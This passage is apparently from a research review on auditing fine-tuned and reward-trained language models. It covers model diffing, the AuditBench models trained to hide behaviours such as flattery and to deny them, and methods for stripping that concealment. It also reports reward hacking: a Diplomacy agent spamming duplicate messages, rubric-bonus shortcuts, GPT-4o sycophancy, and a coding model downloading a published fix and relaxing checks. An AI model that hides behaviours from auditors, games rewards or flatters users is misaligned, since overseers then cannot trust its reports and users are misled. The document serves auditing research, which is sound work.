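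The 33 model organisms came from four families. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, one had been trained to express a love of cats, and six had been trained to play the guessing game by giving hints about a secret word.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
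| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat agent's percentages presumably count runs, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model. The researchers ran each agent five times per model, or 165 runs per agent, so 1% is about two runs. The paper's claim that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details therefore depends on a baseline of about two successful runs. The comparison for the broad objective, 91% against 39%, is much more reliable. A statistical analysis that added a second agent model and two more graders also found that access to the lens raised the grades.

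For a model with false beliefs about baking, a score of 2 means the agent identified baking as the subject, and higher scores require specific claims, such as baking at 450°F. The agent could usually name the subject of the training but in most cases could not describe what the model had learned about it. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), which proposes a rival method based on next-token probabilities, also states that the lens recovers only a vague description of the domain.

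The chat agent has difficulty finding false beliefs about baking because a model that holds them answers most questions normally, and a few dozen general conversations would give an auditor no reason to ask about baking. The chat agent did very well on the six word-guessing models because their training made playing the game their normal behaviour. They openly reveal that they are playing it, so an agent can identify the game by talking to them and try to guess the word from the hints.

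The contest also compared the lens only with conversation, not with a describer, a reader SAE, or any method that uses next-token probabilities. Diff Mining, which uses them, later beat the lens on a baking model. Much of the lens's advantage may therefore come from comparing the two models on unrelated text, which is possible with either probabilities or activations.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

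Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its training error by leaning toward baking all the time, whatever the text is about. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the trace:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}} = P\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{T}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

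The matrix $P$ picks out the component of an activation in the direction $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on its training documents and better on other text. All three small models the researchers tested became worse on the training documents. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, while Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

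Mixing in other text during training weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. This is partly because the added text also weakened the models' false beliefs. The beliefs weakened most in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had already disappeared with 4,000 added texts. In the other two models, the beliefs weakened much less than the trace did.

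The researchers report that the lens shows minimal or no traces of chat tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and partial traces of training on a moderately narrow domain. Narrow training remained detectable even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original text predictor, so that the difference included all of the chat tuning. In that test, the agent identified the false fact about as well as before. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models after ordinary post-training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

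This matters for reward training, which usually covers many subjects. None of the 33 models had learned from a reward, so the contest provides no direct evidence about it. The lens detects only a shift that is present at the start of almost any text, and a shift caused by reward training may not appear there. In the invented model that uses more tables, fine-tuning might change activations only at the end of a question that invites a comparison. The lens would then find no shift in the first five tokens of random web pages, even after averaging over 10,000 of them. Reward training on a single narrow task might leave a stronger trace, but that is a guess.

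### The model that assumed a female user

Sampled text fails most clearly on a model that Kempf and colleagues borrowed for their comparison. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had trained Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always fit a user of one gender without stating it. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data to avoid the kind of trace that the lens detects. The model did learn the secret. On two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, it scored far above the original model, which scored close to chance.

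Kempf and colleagues ran their describer and their reader SAE on the version that assumes a woman. Both methods found real differences, but none involved gender. The describer found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, a difference that applied to 83.0% of test pairs and identified the right model in 97.3% of those. It also listed repetition and invented facts. The reader SAE found shorter answers, repetitive or nonsensical text, and more structured explanations from the original model. These differences are side effects of the training, and an auditor reading them would have concluded that the model was slightly damaged.

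Either the methods had missed the assumption or the answers did not contain it. The researchers asked the model questions such as what to wear to a wedding, and it assumed the user was a woman, so the training had worked. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out the assumption, and used the ratings to choose 57 prompts to resample. They found no significant difference between the models, and the assumption appeared in below 7% of each model's answers. At those rates, the original comparison, which used one answer per prompt, would have contained at most about four relevant answers from either model.

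The details of the resampling strengthen the negative result. Two judge models both found that the original model assumed a woman slightly more often overall, the opposite of what the training should have produced, and they disagreed about which model did so more on English prompts. To rule out a shortage of suitable prompts, the researchers had a larger sample of 19,855 prompts rated and kept the 513 with the top rating, but the result was the same. The assumption did appear on some prompts, for example in 30% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a request for an article on staying safe in Morocco, but the models did not differ consistently.

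An agent that writes its own prompts did no better. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind applied their text-only agent to the same model. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote single plain paragraphs, left out reminders that it was an AI, and gave code without formatting. Spot checks suggested that several of these findings were true, but none concerned the user's gender. The agent could have asked about wedding clothes, but it had no reason to. The researchers attribute the failure to the model organism, and suspect that many such models differ from their originals in ways more noticeable than the intended change.

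Cywiński and colleagues tested methods with internal access on this model and two others. While the model was refusing to state the user's gender, they read its activations with the logit lens, with an SAE, and by comparing each activation with the vectors the model uses for individual tokens. In examples they describe as cherry-picked, these readings clearly indicated that the user was a woman, though the model claimed not to know. On all three kinds of model, the logit lens and the SAE consistently helped an auditor guess the secret.

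Some text-based methods worked better still on the gender model, even though comparing its ordinary answers had failed. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, perhaps because the model had learned to withhold the secret only in the assistant's turns.

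The auditor's task was also far easier than the one Kempf and colleagues had set. The auditor knew in advance that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female, so guessing would be right half the time. The methods read one model's activations and did not compare them with the original's. Kempf and colleagues suggest that internal access could plausibly have revealed the assumption. These results show that the activations contain the information, but not that comparing activations would have ranked gender first for someone who wasn't looking for it. There is particular reason to doubt that the Activation Difference Lens would have done so, because its agents failed on false-fact models trained on equal amounts of relevant and unrelated text, and the gender model's training data were far more diluted.

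### AuditBench

The largest comparison of auditing tools produced the opposite ranking to the lens contest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

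The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to activations | Success rate |
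|---|---|---|
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the answer, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
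| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model accounted for most of the difference. It writes a varied set of inputs, runs the target model on them and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent had the prefilling tool, it often prefilled words that the target model would probably have written anyway.

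The other tools with internal access were SAEs, the logit lens, a second form of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Of these, activation oracles and the second form of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Training mattered as much as the choice of tool. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools with internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, which used both good and bad examples, they scored more than three points below chat alone. Results for the text-based tools also depended on training. Raw text completion succeeded in 86.6%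 of runs on the easiest group, presumably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write more of them when prompted this way. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some of the gap comes from how the agent used the information it received. For a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE pointed to latents about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The SAE was more helpful for a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where its latents led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent identified that behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 1 with chat alone, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two of the text-based tools.

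### Why the two contests disagree

AuditBench did not test the Activation Difference Lens, and its tools with internal access each read or change a single model without comparing it with its base. The lens subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which removes what the two models have in common. An SAE applied to the fine-tuned model alone returns mostly latents unrelated to the fine-tuning. The poor results for SAEs and the logit lens in AuditBench are therefore weak evidence about activation-level diffing.

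The text-based methods were also much stronger in AuditBench than in the lens comparison, where the chat agent could only send messages. An AuditBench agent with only that ability succeeded in about a third of runs. The three best tools require the auditor to supply raw text, write part of the model's answer or generate the user's turn. Many public interfaces do not allow all of this, though none of it requires the model's weights.

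The models also differ. Most of those in the lens contest had learned a single subject and had no training in concealment, which suits a method that looks for a constant bias toward one subject. The conversation-trained models in AuditBench learned from equal amounts of demonstrations and ordinary chat. In the mixing experiment, the lens stopped helping agents at that same proportion. Sheshadri and colleagues note that document-trained models may be especially easy for interpretability methods, and cite the lens result as evidence. Their own models are also narrow fine-tunes, which they list as a limitation.

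AuditBench allows ten guesses, which makes success easier, but a guess has to describe the behaviour. In the lens contest, naming the subject was enough for a score of 2. The 91% and the 58.0% therefore measure different things. The lens agent's 30% for a score of at least 4 is closer to what AuditBench measures, though still not equivalent.

### Cutting down the weight difference

Two other methods do compare the AuditBench models with a base model. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues introduced both in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. One works on the weights themselves. AuditBench trained its models with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition rewrites any such correction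 as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and writes to one output direction $\mathbf{u}_i$. Rank truncation keeps only the strongest piece of every correction and adds it back to the base model. The online post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports that most corrections in the AuditBench model studied there have one dominant piece. The stable rank of the corrections, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, is mostly between 1 and 2. If the strengths $\sigma_i$ were 10, 3 and 1, it would be 1.1. The post's hypothesis is that the strongest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker pieces hold the training against confession, so truncation would produce a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides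 it.

The post tests this by giving each truncated model 15 prompts that invite a confession, then having GPT-5 make ten guesses about the model's secret training from the answers. GPT-5 succeeded for 85–98% of the document-trained models and 18–38% of the conversation-trained ones. One truncated model, trained to praise only Anthropic's researchers, said that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. With the full correction, the model gave a bland answer about hedging.

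Removing the concealment helps only if the model would otherwise confess. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed in 59% of cases and the conversation-trained ones in 10.5%, which probably explains much of the gap. AuditBench is also a favourable setting, because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate corrections and added them together, which may make them easier to separate than in a normally trained model. The post's comparison with AuditBench's tools is not like for like, because the investigators differed (GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and the other tools did not use the base model. The post describes its explanation as speculative and unverified.

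*Watch the Weights* gives some independent evidence that a few directions in the weight difference carry new behaviour. Its method monitors activations along the strongest directions, and it stopped up to 100% of attacks on models with a hidden trigger, with false alarms in under 1.2% of cases.

### Adversarial decoding

The other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding, does not need access to the model's weights. Like the amplification that Goodfire tested, it exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and those of a reference model. Training a model not to confess can make the revealing words too unlikely to be sampled, and exaggerating the difference makes them likely enough to be sampled again.

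Naphade and colleagues report that adversarial decoding matched rank truncation on AuditBench, so at least on these models, direct access to the weight difference gave no advantage over next-token scores. Adversarial decoding also worked without the base model, when they used a model with a safety prompt as the reference. An auditor could therefore use it on a model whose earlier version is unavailable, if the developer supplies logits.

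*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also uses AuditBench models, but its method tests for a behaviour the auditor already suspects. It trains 3–25% of a model's parameters toward that behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in a model that already had it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. It is more useful for confirming a suspected behaviour than for finding an unknown one.

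Rank truncation depends heavily on each model having only one hidden behaviour. The post also reports a test on the Llama model trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, where the corrections have much higher stable ranks. The agent had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52 biases. It identified none when one piece of each correction was kept, and three when either two or three pieces were kept. With three pieces, it also began to suspect that the model's habits were related to reward models.

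## What do sampled outputs reveal after training on a reward?

In those contests, researchers could compare an auditor's description with a known answer, which they usually can't do after training on a reward. The designers know which outputs earn high scores, but they have to examine the trained model to find out how it learned to earn them.

### Training a model to play Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a major power and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate between moves and may break their promises. The model used tool calls to send messages, submit orders and keep a diary.

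The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model plays 16 games from identical starting conditions, and a program adds up the reward $R_i$ for each game. A game's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

Training makes the actions in games with a positive advantage more probable and those in games with a negative advantage less probable. Yan and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting behaviour. The reward had five parts:

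| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1.0 or −1.0 |
| Each centre held above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Sending a message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Sending a message in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| A malformed tool call | −0.1 |

Each training run had 25 batches, and each batch contained eight groups of 16 games, so two runs produced 6,400 trajectories. Each trajectory was the full record of one game and was about 50,000 tokens long. The model improved in one run but not in the other.

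To find out what had changed, Yan and colleagues used a reader SAE and a describer, mostly on 900 trajectories from the successful run. The reader was Google's Gemma 3 27B with an SAE of about 262,000 latents. They looked for latents whose firing on the agent's own text rose or fell from batch to batch, rather than comparing two models. A language model labelled the latents, rated how interesting each was and grouped those that seemed to capture the same behaviour. One group of four latents, for example, covered references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles.

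The describer summarized the games in stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 summaries from each batch into another 10,000. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed how behaviour had changed during training.

The describer reported broad changes, such as alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy and fewer errors with the game's tools. The reader SAE found narrower habits that the describer mostly missed. The agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona, issued ultimatums and switched to foreign languages in its messages. The latents for empire and royal titles rose sharply at batch 13, and so did counts of related keywords.

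### Testing the hypotheses on models and people

To check a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed a language model judge two passages of 250 tokens, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asked which came later in training. They then asked again with the hypothesis included. A hypothesis passed if it made the answers of three judge models significantly more accurate. Separately, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their sources, answering yes or no to whether each was worth exploring and whether they could apply it unambiguously to new examples.

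| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the judge test | Experts: worth exploring | Experts: easy to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped latents | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Describer | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The experts liked the describer's hypotheses best, but those hypotheses helped the judges least often. Grouped latents had a large lead in the judge test. Nine of 20 hypotheses from single latents helped the judges, compared with three of 14 from the describer, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. On average, both sets raised the judges' accuracy by about eight percentage points. One describer hypothesis, that the agent proposes pacts while planning to attack the same powers, raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

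Yan and colleagues' choice of passages also made the judge test easier. For a behaviour said to increase, they took the late passage from places where the latent had fired and chose the early passage at random. A judge told that royal titles become more common, who sees them in only one passage, will nearly always pick correctly. The test therefore shows that a behaviour is easy to recognize. The evidence that it became more common comes from the latent's correlation with training and, for some behaviours, from keyword counts.

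In a second user study, 32 volunteers did the judges' task on up to five pairs of passages, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Without one, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Of the 12 hypotheses from the reader SAE, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it. Of the six from the describer, only the one about growing hostility to Germany raised accuracy. The other five lowered it, which is why Yan and colleagues call such hypotheses "worse than useless".

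Results varied widely across hypotheses. People were right every time when they learned that the agent increasingly spoke of "my territory" and "your domain", and wrong every time when they learned that it struggled less with the tool for submitting orders. The study collected only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, about 15 each, so any one of these figures could be far off.

Two features of the task probably explain the harm. First, some hypotheses concern things that a short passage rarely shows. The hypothesis that the model increasingly used foreign languages helped the language model judges but misled people, and Yan and colleagues note that several of the pairs contained no foreign language. Second, the wording may have mattered. All three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming rarer lowered accuracy. For these, the later passage lacks the behaviour, and people can easily get this backwards.

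Yan and colleagues also tested whether the habits helped win games. They added descriptions and examples of ten habits to the instructions of a Qwen3 model that had not trained on Diplomacy, and its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 and describe ten games per condition. If the published spreads are standard deviations, though, that p-value requires 20 games per condition, and ten games would give one slightly above 0.05.

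### Why the ranking differs from the one for chat models

On pairs of chat models, Kempf and colleagues had found the describer and the reader SAE about equally accurate. The describer is at a disadvantage on the Diplomacy trajectories because they are much longer than chat answers. It read both chat answers in full, but in the Diplomacy study, 36 games of 50,000 tokens each were condensed into one 10,000-token summary, a reduction of 180 to one. A summary that short can mention an alliance against Germany but will probably omit a change in how the agent addresses other players. The reader SAE doesn't summarize, so it can detect a phrase wherever it occurs.

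The test also favoured the kind of hypothesis an SAE produces. A 250-token passage is about 0.5% of a game, so it can contain an ultimatum but can't show that the agent is less likely to lose early. Kempf and colleagues' judge read whole answers to the same prompt, so it could check a general claim about the model's manner.

The instructions for writing the hypotheses also differed. The model that grouped the latents had to include specific words and phrases that a monitor could look for, whereas the describer only had to describe the behaviour concisely. Part of the 90% may therefore reflect more concrete wording. The Diplomacy result is good evidence for using latents on long records of an agent's actions, but weak evidence about which method better describes changes in ordinary chat.

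### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One latent that changed during training fired when the agent sent the same message more than once. This behaviour follows directly from the reward. Fifty messages in movement phases earn as much as capturing a supply centre, and a repeated message earns as much as a new one. GRPO amplifies even small differences in reward because it compares games within a group. If two games end with the same territory, the one with 25 more messages gets 0.5 more reward.

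While reading these trajectories, Yan and colleagues found that the agent had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second latent tracked these entries, and its strength was highly correlated with the first latent's. Searches for the repeated text confirmed both patterns. Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. A developer who looked only for rewarded behaviour would have missed the diary entries.

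The sampled text does not prove that the reward for messages caused the repeated diary entries. The trained model also produced corrupted text and other degenerate output, so a general tendency to repeat itself could have caused both. Yan and colleagues did not repeat the training without the reward, which would have separated the two explanations. They acknowledge that their causal claims are largely untested.

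The successful and failed runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but from batch 6 a simple classifier using 20 latents could usually identify which run a trajectory came from. Most of the signal came from one latent that fired when the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase, which it learned to do only in the successful run. Yan and colleagues already had both complete runs when they found this latent, so it is unclear whether a developer watching a single run would recognize it as a warning.

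### Dating a shortcut

A habit that grows during training has a starting point, and developers need to know it if they want to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could find it from sampled outputs. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and this score is the reward. Wang and colleagues gave the reward a known flaw by adding a bonus:

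$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen trait in the answer and 0 otherwise. The traits were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and on health questions from HealthBench, with one trait per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus.

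Exploiting the self-praise bonus damaged the model. The model trained on VerInstruct with the bonus scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after the same training without it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, slightly above its score before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader gives higher scores to the same traits that the bonus rewarded, in which case the benchmark could not show the damage.

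Because they could see both parts of the reward, they could date the onset of each shortcut. They set it at the first step where two measures both passed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and unbiased rewards, and the share of top-scoring answers with the trait. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, using the most common onset as the reference date and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval.

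The detecting agent received the prompts, the answers, the total scores and the criteria, but neither part of the reward. It could read samples from any step, count words, run its own code and record its hypotheses. The table compares the dates from the better of the agent's two versions with the reference.

| Training run and rewarded trait | Reference onset (interval) | Agent's date | Agent's label for the shortcut |
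|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Meta-commentary framing |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Verbosity and repetition of "empower" |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | Format template |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise framing |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Length inflation |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Meta-commentary padding |

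Four dates fall inside the interval, and the other two are five and six steps early. The agent's labels for the shortcuts are less reliable. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the agent cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but called the shortcut length inflation. The other version of the agent dated the HealthBench self-praise to within one step but labelled it a format template. A developer would know which checkpoint to inspect but might look for the wrong behavior.

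Wang and colleagues also published four individual searches. Three ended close to the reference step, at 91 against a reference of 91, 115 against 116, and 480 against 478. In each, the agent sampled checkpoints from across the whole run and noticed a suspicious trait. It then measured how common the trait was at several steps, found the stretch where the trait became more common, and sampled that stretch more densely. For the self-praise run, counting words was less useful, so the agent relied more on reading high-scoring answers.

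The fourth search, in a development run with a different model, dated the "empower" shortcut to step 631, the last checkpoint, 515 steps after the reference onset at step 116. The agent had mainly compared the first and last checkpoints, found the word everywhere in the last one, and reported that step as the onset. A developer who trusted this date and went back one checkpoint would have kept a model that was already exploiting the reward. The two-model comparisons that describers usually run can likewise show that a habit exists but not when it began.

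A monitor that judges each checkpoint separately can miss shortcuts even if it sees many checkpoints. Wang and colleagues tested such a monitor on three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints. It missed three of the six shortcuts, and showing it the scores did not help. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal on its own and is suspicious only if the reader knows that earlier answers did not end that way.

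A comparison can also miss a shortcut if the "before" model is saved after the shortcut has begun. Shortcuts began earlier when the trait already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because ordinary training then reinforced it from the start. The blessing phrases took hold by step 68, so they would appear in both the "before" and "after" models if a developer saved the first checkpoint at step 100.

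All six runs contained a shortcut, so the test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one. The shortcuts were also all in wording or layout, and Wang and colleagues warn that subtler ones may need richer comparison or human review.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused a shift of this subtler kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

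The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its early assessment is that each change may have contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's outputs. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and measures their reactions, people seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

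The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses such ratings. The testers could notice the shift because they compared the model's manner with what they expected.

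OpenAI does not report using a describer. One that compared the old and new versions might well have noticed more flattery, since describers are good at detecting differences in tone. But it could also have missed the shift, as Dunlap and colleagues' system missed weaknesses that the model under study shared with GPT-4o, the system's proposer.

In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. A comparison based on one answer per prompt also misses these changes. A supportive reply to one angry message may be harmless, but agreeing with a user's anger for weeks may not be, and only a long conversation would show the difference.

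### Which shifts are easy to see in text

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" was much easier to detect than its sycophancy, because anyone can count a word. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT‑5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so an average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other. The next model, GPT‑5.5, had the same problem because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT‑5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

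Sampled text is most useful for finding reward-driven changes that recur in short passages, such as a favourite word, a closing phrase, a layout or a repeated tool call. It is less useful for finding changes of degree, such as slightly more agreement in every answer, or changes that appear only over a whole game or a long relationship with a user.

Some shortcuts appear in the steps a model takes but not in its final answer. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives examples from training on coding tasks, where the model was rewarded if its repair passed the tests. Asked to correct a misleading error message in the astronomy library Astropy, the model reasoned, "Let me just look at the file directly from the GitHub raw URL." It then downloaded the file, which contained the published fix. Someone reading only the finished patch would see a correct repair and miss the shortcut, which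 is visible only in the model's reasoning and its download command.

Xiaomi audited such records throughout training and used a grading model to set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed this kind of hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories. That figure excludes hacks the grader missed, and other habits can raise the test score without copying an answer. Separate audits found that models trained without this grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and changed settings specific to the evaluation. An auditor can find these habits by reading the code but not by looking at the pass rate, which they can raise.

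## What do activations reveal after training on a reward?

A developer who saves copies of a model during reinforcement learning can compare the copies' activations as well as their text. The Diplomacy study also followed latents through training, but they came from a third model that read the games. To follow the trained model's own concepts, researchers need a dictionary whose latents mean the same thing at every checkpoint. Training a separate SAE for each checkpoint would not work, because the order of latents in each SAE is arbitrary, so latent 500 at one checkpoint would be unrelated to latent 500 at the next.

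### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all its checkpoints, then freeze it, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Each latent keeps the same direction, so if it fires more strongly at a later checkpoint, the change is in the model rather than in the SAE.

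Their main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 28 layers, on maths problems. A program rewarded the model only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, either a pair of answer tags or a LaTeX box. They saved the model every 50 steps up to step 600, which gives 13 checkpoints including the base model. The SAE had 12,288 latents, took its input from layer 27 and kept the 32 strongest latents for each activation.

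Let $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ be the strength of latent $f$ on example $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The researchers average this strength over the $N$ examples, and the drift of a latent is the change in its average from the base model to the last checkpoint $T$:

$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Suppose a latent for tables fires with strength 0.5 on 2% of the prompts before training and on 10% afterwards. Its average rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so its drift is 0.04. The drift would be the same if the latent still fired on only 2% of the prompts but five times as strongly, so the researchers also track how often each latent fires.

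Only about ten latents changed substantially, and they changed smoothly over the run. Du and colleagues repeated the measurement with a separate SAE at each of four earlier layers. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a small, focused edit near the model's output.

The drift may be larger than "small" suggests. In a comparison of several training runs, the same paper lists drifts of 0.11 to 0.81 for individual amplified latents, far above its stated maximum of 0.060, and does not explain the difference. The SAE also leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a change in that part would not show up as drift in any latent.

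The researchers also measured the drift at only one position, the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. This is a sensible place to look because chat models seem to store a summary of the request there, but the drift would miss a change that occurs only in the middle of a solution. To name the latents, the researchers instead used the tokens of the generated answers on which each latent fired most strongly.

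By that test, the amplified latents fire on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. The suppressed ones fire on connecting text and on the things and units a problem mentions. The researchers also identified latents whose strength rose steadily with the reward, and most of these also fire on paragraph breaks, newlines and Markdown structure.

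The list of amplified latents depends partly on the training algorithm. Between GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the most suppressed latents overlapped by 0.61 (1 would mean identical lists), but the most amplified ones overlapped by only 0.28.

### Does steering recover 80% of the gain?

A latent can become more active during training without contributing to the higher score. To test this, Du and colleagues took the amplified latents' directions, multiplied them by a dose $\alpha$, and added them to the base model's activations at layer 27. They graded the answers in three ways. Strict accuracy requires the right number in the right wrapper, as the reward does. Lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper. The tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the number is right.

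| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
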